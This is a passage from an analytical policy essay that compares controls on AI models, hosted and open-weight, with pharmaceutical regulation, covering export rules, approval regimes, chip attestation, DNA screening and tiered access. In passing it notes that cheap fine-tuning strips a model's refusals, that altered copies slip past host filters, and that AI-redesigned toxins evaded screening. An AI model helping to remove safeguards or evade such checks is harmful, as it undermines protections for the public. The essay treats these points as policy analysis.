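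If every American company switched to another supplier, the country would depend less on China, which is the chairs' main concern, but the models would not be recalled, because the weights would still be on other people's computers. In the statement Anthropic posted in July, Amodei opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models partly for this reason. He argued that such a ban does nothing about misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

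One of the chairs' examples supports him. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to the public reports the chairs cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule about what American companies may install would not have stopped the attack.

### China's exemption for public technology

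The Chinese government has considered the same problem as an exporter. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of these technologies, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of the other 26, including AI that helps to find software flaws. The commerce ministry says it worries that hostile groups could use such tools against power grids, defence systems and government networks.

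Beijing's tighter AI export controls would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The exemption is sensible because an export licence can't bring back a file that people abroad already have. But it also lets a developer remove a technology from the controls by publishing it, so the government can intervene only before publication.

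The draft makes little use of that chance, because open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry describes as close to approval on filing. The commentary *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by the state-affiliated account 玉渊谭天 (2026), reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the interim rules and completed open-source releases within a week of the announcement. It also lists some of the draft's criteria for a powerful model, such as more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

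The draft is stricter about private installations. If a Chinese company installs a restricted model on computers abroad, that normally counts as an export, but selling the model's answers over the internet does not. This matches the distinction between weights and hosted models, since only installation puts the model itself in another country.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules could be tougher. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. A limit on unreleased models would come early enough to work.

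### Scarce chips and unwilling hosts

A surviving copy of a model does no harm until somebody runs it, and running the largest models requires an expensive server. Most people can't afford one, but a government or a rich criminal gang can. Others can keep the file until the equipment gets cheaper, because the weights don't degrade over time.

Smaller models don't need a server. In November 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the weights take up 13.5 gigabytes and fit in a good laptop's memory. A trillion parameters compressed the same way would take up 500 gigabytes. Scarce hardware therefore makes the largest models hard to run, but it is hardly an obstacle for a model of this size.

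Hosting sites and cloud companies can also hinder the use of a released model by refusing to carry it. Tse and colleagues count them among the main remaining means of control after publication, since they can check who their users are and watch for misuse. Removing a model from a site makes it harder to find, and a hobbyist may give up. Honest businesses will probably stop using it too, because they don't want to depend on something their suppliers have banned.

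But Tse and colleagues also point out that restrictions on an original model often disappear when somebody uploads an altered version. A site that looks for exact copies of a file will miss one with a few numbers changed. A cloud company that rents out bare servers may not know which model a customer is running. People can also share the weights without a hosting site, as they did with LLaMA after its leak. When hosts refuse to carry a model, they can greatly reduce the number of users, which helps against common crimes such as fraud, but they can't stop an attacker who already has the file and a server.

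### When an old model stops being dangerous

China's commerce ministry plans to take outdated technology off its control list, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). This makes sense for trade, because a competitor gains little from technology it has already overtaken. The same reasoning may not apply to dangerous models. An old model may still need to be recalled even if everyone moves on to something better within a year.

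Whether a model can help to hurt someone depends on how its abilities compare with the victim's defences. The release of a better model doesn't change that, even though people then stop using the old one for most work. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in June 2026. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.AI could build complete software exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That ability was new to most criminals, even though it was out of date for Anthropic's customers. An unpatched computer was as exposed to it as it would have been in April.

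In cybersecurity, defenders can make an old model much less dangerous. Suppose a model can find 80 of the 100 flaws in a program. If the program's maker uses the model first, repairs those 80 flaws and gets the update to every user, an attacker with the same model will find little, though a newer model could find some of the other 20. Each new version of the program will have flaws of its own, so the maker has to repeat the search. If a hospital scanner runs the program and nobody updates it, all 100 flaws remain, and the old model can find 80 of them for as long as the scanner is in use.

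In their framework, Tse and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk partly by how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. The same model can therefore be above the threshold one year and below it in a later one, but only if someone improves the society's defences in the meantime.

Recalling every copy of an old model would achieve very little if people can freely download a more dangerous successor.

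Biology is the hardest case because a virus made with an old model's help is no less infectious. A copy that survived from 2026 could give the same help in 2036, probably on a much cheaper computer. That help will stop mattering only if defences outside the model improve, for example if DNA synthesis companies learn to recognise and refuse orders for the dangerous sequence, or if a vaccine is ready. Amodei expects such defences to take years to build.

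## Which parts of pharmaceutical control survive

Medicines are subject to several separate controls. The regulator requires tests before a medicine goes on sale, licenses the companies that supply it and collects reports of harm afterwards. Thalidomide's manufacturer also registers each patient, checks each dispensing and can stop supply. Governments and AI developers could adopt some of these controls without the others.

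| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | Works | Works, if testers also try altered versions |
| Certifying suppliers | Works for the developer and its cloud partners | Reaches hosting sites and cloud companies, but anyone can pass on a copy |
| Registering users | Works for direct customers | Fails |
| Checking each use | Works as well as the filters do | Fails |
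| Reporting harms | Works | Works, but reports are harder to trace to a model |
| Stopping supply | Works within hours | Stops only the official copy |

Testing matters most for an open-weight model, because the developer loses most other controls once it publishes the weights. When people call for an "FDA for AI", they usually mean testing.

### Approval before release

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask in *An FDA for AI?* what drug approval depends on and whether AI meets the same conditions. They define **approval regulation** as rules that require a company to test its product and let a regulator decide from the results whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. The tests and the veto strengthen each other, because companies that need the FDA's permission run trials the way it wants, and the results let it judge the drug. Drug companies also earn most from their newest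 products, so they have a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

Large AI developers would have the same reason, since they release new models often. But Carpenter and Ezell find that AI fits drug-style approval badly in other ways. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so doctors can combine their experiences, whereas an AI model changes whenever somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

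There is little risk that anyone will steal and use a drug that failed its trials, but a model that fails a safety test may be worth stealing because of the ability that made it fail. The risk therefore begins during training, and Carpenter and Ezell ask whether some approvals should come before a large training run rather than before release.

Regulators also know much more about how drugs cause harm than about how AI models do. Liver damage, for example, has standard measurements and is common enough for statisticians to estimate how often a drug will cause it. Nobody has such estimates for a pandemic started with an AI model's help. Testers can try to provoke dangerous behaviour in a model, but they tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough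 fall in house prices.

Enforcement would be harder too. Selling an unapproved medicine openly is difficult, partly because insurers won't pay for it, whereas a small or foreign AI laboratory could release a model without asking anybody. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish their tests once a drug is on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

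Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of AI models may not exist yet, though they could develop. They would have AI regulation grow gradually, as drug regulation did. A 1906 American law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not veto them in advance. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and, after the thalidomide disaster, required proof that a drug works in 1962. Better statistics and clinical trials made these later rules possible. For AI, regulators could start with registration, incident reports and common testing methods, and learn from them whether a veto would work. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms might come before regulators have learned enough.

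Some of the tests that were missing in 2024 now exist for cybersecurity. AISI can measure how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes, so a regulator could set a limit and test models against it. Models' biological capabilities are harder to test because it would be unsafe to let volunteers try to make a dangerous virus.

For open-weight models, the tests would have to cover the most dangerous version an attacker could make, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. A national veto would bind only developers the country can punish. An American regulator could stop an American company from publishing weights, but not Z.AI or Moonshot.

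### The White House and the "FDA drug"

On 6 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that developers might have to prove future models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that the White House was studying an executive order to create such a process.

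The draft order was much milder. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked text that would have given the government 90 days' access to the most capable models before launch, but only if developers agreed. Trump still postponed the signing on 21 May because he feared the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

He signed a revised version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a voluntary arrangement with three parts:

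- A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Its tests cover only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers.

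Görgen thinks the comparison with the FDA is misleading. The FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comments on its rules and publishes its evaluations, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Intelligence agencies do most of their work in secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed to it at a meeting that month, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

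On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord, this time on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up its terms: the signatories press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Review was officially voluntary, but the government had already shown that it could stop a model. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). DW reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

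The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes drug-style approval for AI, but argues that a formal version would at least require officials to give technical reasons and follow rules set by Congress. In June, by Cato's account, the government acted on verbal evidence and Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato fears that officials could use such loose powers to punish companies they dislike.

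The June episode is better evidence for the complaint about procedure than for the fear of punishment. Cato infers that companies that skip the voluntary tests will face retaliation, but it also reports that Anthropic says it had already worked with officials on testing. Outsiders cannot tell whether politics played a part, because the government published neither a standard nor its reasons. The government could publish which test failures would lead it to block a model, while keeping the questions secret so that nobody trains a model to pass them.

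### A power to block releases

Amodei wants Congress to make review compulsory. Under his June proposal, independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release or reverse it. To limit favouritism, this power would cover only those four dangers. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government inspects.

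TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft that Politico obtained. The draft would allow blocking only for models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. To apply these numerical limits, a tester would have to forecast harm that has not happened, which Carpenter and Ezell find is the weakest part of AI testing.

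Senate negotiators were considering a similar power in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court, which would meet part of Cato's objection. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

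The power to reverse a release is useful only for hosted models. For open weights, the government would have to act before publication. A computing threshold could also miss a rival that reaches the same ability with less computing. Moonshot may have done this with Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 with about a tenth of the computing.

Other critics object to any approval system because delays can cause deaths. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease. The FDA approved the first one three years after Europe did and took even longer to allow its main uses, and the essay cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when a drug they approve injures people, but rarely when people die waiting for one, so they tend to be too cautious. The essay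 adds that start-ups can't pay for the lawyers or survive the wait as large companies can, and that requiring permission for a tool that produces speech may violate the US Constitution.

The argument about officials' incentives is good, and Amodei partly agrees with it. He wants the FDA to speed up its reviews of drugs that AI helps to discover, which he says typically take seven to eight years. But the AI reviews under discussion are far shorter. Out of Control suggests that a model stays current for 10 to 15 months. A 30-day review would take up 7% to 10% of that time, and the abandoned 90-day version 20% to 30%. Customers can also use the previous model while they wait, but some patients have no other treatment.

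The same caution kept thalidomide off general sale in the United States. When Frances Kelsey delayed its approval in 1960, she could not have known how many children she would protect, because the evidence of birth defects came later. Under a rule that counted only the patients who went without a sedative, she should have approved it.

### Certified suppliers without a counter

Certifying the suppliers of a hosted model is fairly easy because there are few of them. A government could require the developer and its cloud partners to check customers, keep records and pass inspections, much as the thalidomide programme does with pharmacies. Resellers would still try to operate outside the system, but an inspector could ask a certified cloud company to explain why it had not noticed them.

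Certification can influence honest businesses that use open-weight models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that under the European Union's revised product liability law, companies that deploy modified models can be liable for harm the models cause. A hospital supplier therefore has good reason to check a model before building it into a product. A criminal who downloads the same model has little reason to check it, because he has no customers who might sue him and no certificate to lose.

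Carpenter and Ezell note that drug control also relies on licensed professions and courts, which developed partly independently of the FDA. A pharmacist who breaks the rules may lose her career. Most people who deploy AI models have no comparable licence, and creating one would take years, even for a narrow group such as professional security testers.

Registers and checks on each use require an intermediary between the product and the user. A hosted model's developer fills that role for every request, but a downloaded model has no intermediary, so a law requiring its users to register would affect only those who chose to obey it.

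### Harm reports and emergency shutdowns

Incident reporting doesn't require control of the product, so it can work for both hosted and open-weight models. Doctors discovered thalidomide's effects by noticing unusual injuries and telling one another. The FDA now collects such reports in a national system, and a US government advisory committee has proposed something similar for AI. Amodei would also require developers to report serious incidents promptly.

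When someone reports harm from a hosted model, the developer can check its logs to find out what the model did. A bank attacked with the help of an open-weight model may never learn which model the attacker used. Thalidomide caused distinctive injuries, but malicious software doesn't usually show which model produced it. Investigators also can't assume that altered copies of a model will behave the same way.

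Reports about open-weight models are still useful. They show which abilities people misuse, so developers can test the next release for those abilities and defenders can prepare. They can also correct exaggerated fears if a supposedly dangerous ability rarely leads to harm.

A bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that this is technically easy for a hosted model, but an order to the company would not shut down other people's copies of a published model.

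### Chips and data centres

The equipment that trains and runs AI models is expensive and hard to make. Gomes quotes other researchers who describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that officials can notice a large data centre, keep particular buyers from getting chips and count how many chips a buyer has. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so supply depends on a few companies, as it does with thalidomide. But unlike a capsule, a chip can be reused for years.

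The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a developer that can't import the chips may be able to rent them in another country's data centre. Researchers quoted by Gomes list this cloud access as a way around the controls, along with smuggling and the use of chips that the rules don't cover. A government could narrow this gap by requiring a licence for remote use as well as for sales.

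Such a rule could lengthen the lead of closed models. Suppose it doubled the time between a Chinese developer's major releases from six months to a year. If a new capability appears at a random time between two releases, the average wait for the next release would rise from three months to six. Other developers might publish an equal model sooner, so the overall lead would probably grow by less than three months.

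But a licence controls who gets computing power, not what they do with it. It would not stop an American who downloads Kimi K3 to attack a hospital, or someone who misuses a small model on a laptop. Enforcing it would also depend on finding the chips. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, over twice the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

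Requiring data centres to report very large training runs could also alert regulators before a model exists. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies that supply computing power may be able to detect when a leading model is being trained, because training uses so much of it. This requirement would miss most fine-tuning, including attacks that remove a model's refusals for a few dollars.

### Synthetic DNA

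In biology, a physical control can still apply after a model has given its answer. Someone with instructions for making a virus still needs materials, and laboratories often order DNA from companies that build it to a customer's design. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, staff investigate before shipping the order.

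This is closer to a pharmacy than anything that can be built around an open-weight model. The company supplies a physical product and can refuse an individual order, whether the customer's instructions came from a hosted model, a stolen one or a textbook.

American rules on synthetic DNA have worked mainly through research funding. Under a 2024 White House framework, scientists with federal grants were to buy only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. Suppliers were to check stretches of 200 genetic letters at first and 50 from October 2026, because buyers can join short pieces together. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

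Rules tied to grants don't cover people who spend their own money, and those are the buyers it is most important to screen. An attacker could also split a DNA order among several suppliers, so that each sees only a harmless fragment, or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught most of the redesigned toxins, but not all.

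A law that required every supplier and every maker of benchtop machines to screen orders would close some of these gaps, particularly if suppliers could compare orders with one another. It still would not stop an attacker who grew a virus from a natural sample. Cybersecurity has no comparable step, because an attacker needs only a computer and a connection, so defenders have to repair the software.

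### Sorting models into tiers

If some controls work only while a model is hosted, one answer is to host the most dangerous models and publish the rest. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers:

| Tier | Intended use | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Education | Open weights and anonymous use |
| 2 | Research and development | Registration and monitoring that increase with ability |
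| 3 | The most capable systems, for uses such as defence and critical infrastructure | Vetted organisations only, with full records and no public weights |

An independent body would score each model on its abilities, how far it acts without supervision, how serious its mistakes could be, and its purpose and safety record. The highest score would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get a dangerous model into the first tier by calling it educational.

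Medicine already restricts drugs roughly by tier. Anyone can buy aspirin, an antibiotic usually requires a prescription, and thalidomide requires enrolment in a special programme. The best argument for tiers in AI is that they restrict few models and let students and small companies download others freely. They also let developers still monitor, repair or withdraw the models that could do the most harm.

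The proposal is weaker in the middle tier, where Toh and Jain would allow some controlled downloads. Meta tried that with LLaMA, and the weights were public within about a week. A harder problem is that other models catch up. If open-weight models match a restricted one after four to eight months, the third tier no longer limits access to the older model's abilities, even if they are still officially listed there. The independent body would have to keep moving abilities to lower tiers as they spread, and use the third tier mainly for new ones.

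### Open models on governed chips

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, would keep weights open and regulate computing instead. He argues that when people can't get a model openly, many will use hidden channels or foreign suppliers, where nobody monitors them. Restriction would then reduce what regulators can see more than it reduces the danger.

He also worries about countries that cannot train their own models. He cites research that found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Open weights let other countries adapt a model and run it themselves. The June suspension of Fable 5 supports his case, because customers worldwide lost access to the model after a dispute between an American company and its government.

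Gomes proposes putting controls into the chips. A chip would have a protected component that could produce a signed record of the work it had done, a process called **attestation**. He suggests three rules to begin with:

1. Chips would record every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, and the hardware would prevent unauthorised copies.
3. Chips would report regularly to a licensing authority and lose some of their abilities if they failed to do so.

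His best argument is that such rules need not cover every chip at once. The international ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer also allowed years for old products to go out of use. He accepts that existing chips will run for years without these controls and that some chips work offline, though he thinks those offline chips could carry licences that need periodic renewal.

Gomes's proposal is open to his own objection to restricting weights, which is that such restrictions miss cheap fine-tuning. He cites the finding that ten examples can remove a model's refusals, but his first rule records only large training runs, so it would miss that attack too. His second rule could stop a stolen or altered model from running, but only if the model cannot run on ordinary chips, in which case its weights are no longer open in the usual sense. Chip controls look more useful for detecting large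 projects than for stopping one person with a small model.

### A buffer for defenders

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls so fast that governments can't stop that ability from spreading without ever more intrusive controls. But the first models to reach that level are expensive, and few companies have them. She calls the time before the ability becomes widely available an **adaptation buffer**, and wants governments to use it to build defences.

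On this view, a restriction succeeds if the defences are ready by the time it fails. Restrictions on thalidomide have no such deadline, because the drug will be as dangerous in pregnancy in 20 years as it is now. For AI, Toner's approach fits the evidence better than a permanent ban, because measured leads last months, which is long enough, for example, to repair and update browsers.

The June order contains a small version of this idea. It told officials to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and prioritise repairs. It also called for wider access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are among the organisations least able to prepare on their own.

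The buffer helps only if someone uses it well, and it may be too short for biology, where vaccines and better monitoring take years. Toner's approach therefore still needs gates. Tiers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new ability on hosted models, and chip rules can do so by slowing the developers who would publish a copy. Governments could finish some defences, such as DNA screening, while the buffer lasts.

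### What a maker owes before an irreversible release

A company that cannot recall its product has a reason to take more care before selling it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued more generally that if a decision can't be undone and waiting will bring new information, waiting has a value of its own because it keeps the other choice available.

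Suppose a model brings $1 billion of benefits a year and has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm a year. Suppose also that a six-month test would have a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How long the harm lasts | One month, until withdrawal | Five years, until defences catch up |
| Expected harm without the test | $17 million | $1 billion |
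| Expected harm that the test prevents | $8 million | $500 million |
| Benefits lost during the test | $500 million | $500 million |

The test isn't worth doing for the hosted model, and its benefits only just match its drawbacks for the open-weight one. If the chance of the flaw were 4%, the open-weight developer should clearly wait. The calculation also assumes that nobody else is about to publish an equally dangerous model. If a rival did so a month later, the test would prevent much less harm.

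The usual reply is that delay also harms people. Out of Control describes a 1988 protest outside the FDA's headquarters, where more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists demanded experimental drugs. They thought patients who faced death without treatment should be free to take the risk. An AI model that speeds up diagnosis or finds a new medicine could likewise save people who will die if its developer holds it back.

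But those patients were asking to risk their own lives. When a developer publishes a model that could help someone make a virus, most of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Thalidomide's rules, likewise, are strict mainly because they protect a child who cannot consent. A developer therefore can't justify a dangerous release just by pointing to users who would accept the risk.

The reply is also weaker when the developer can offer a hosted version. A doctor can use a hosted model to help with a diagnosis without having the weights, so patients can still benefit if the developer doesn't publish them. But withholding the weights does hurt people who can't send their data to another company, and those whose country or employer might lose access to the hosted model.

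The concern about power is harder to answer. If the best models remain available only as hosted services, a few companies and the governments that can give them orders will decide who uses them. Those companies also profit from rules that keep competitors from publishing weights, so their warnings about danger deserve scrutiny. A public standard, independent testing and a right of appeal would limit abuse, but the US government could still cut off access for a country such as Brazil.

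This is a reason to keep any restriction on weights temporary and tied to a particular danger. A developer could host a model first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights once tests of altered versions and the state of defences suggest that publication would add little risk. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 followed roughly this order. The first developer to publish weights with a dangerous ability should take the most care, because later developers add less to what attackers can already do and cannot undo the first release.
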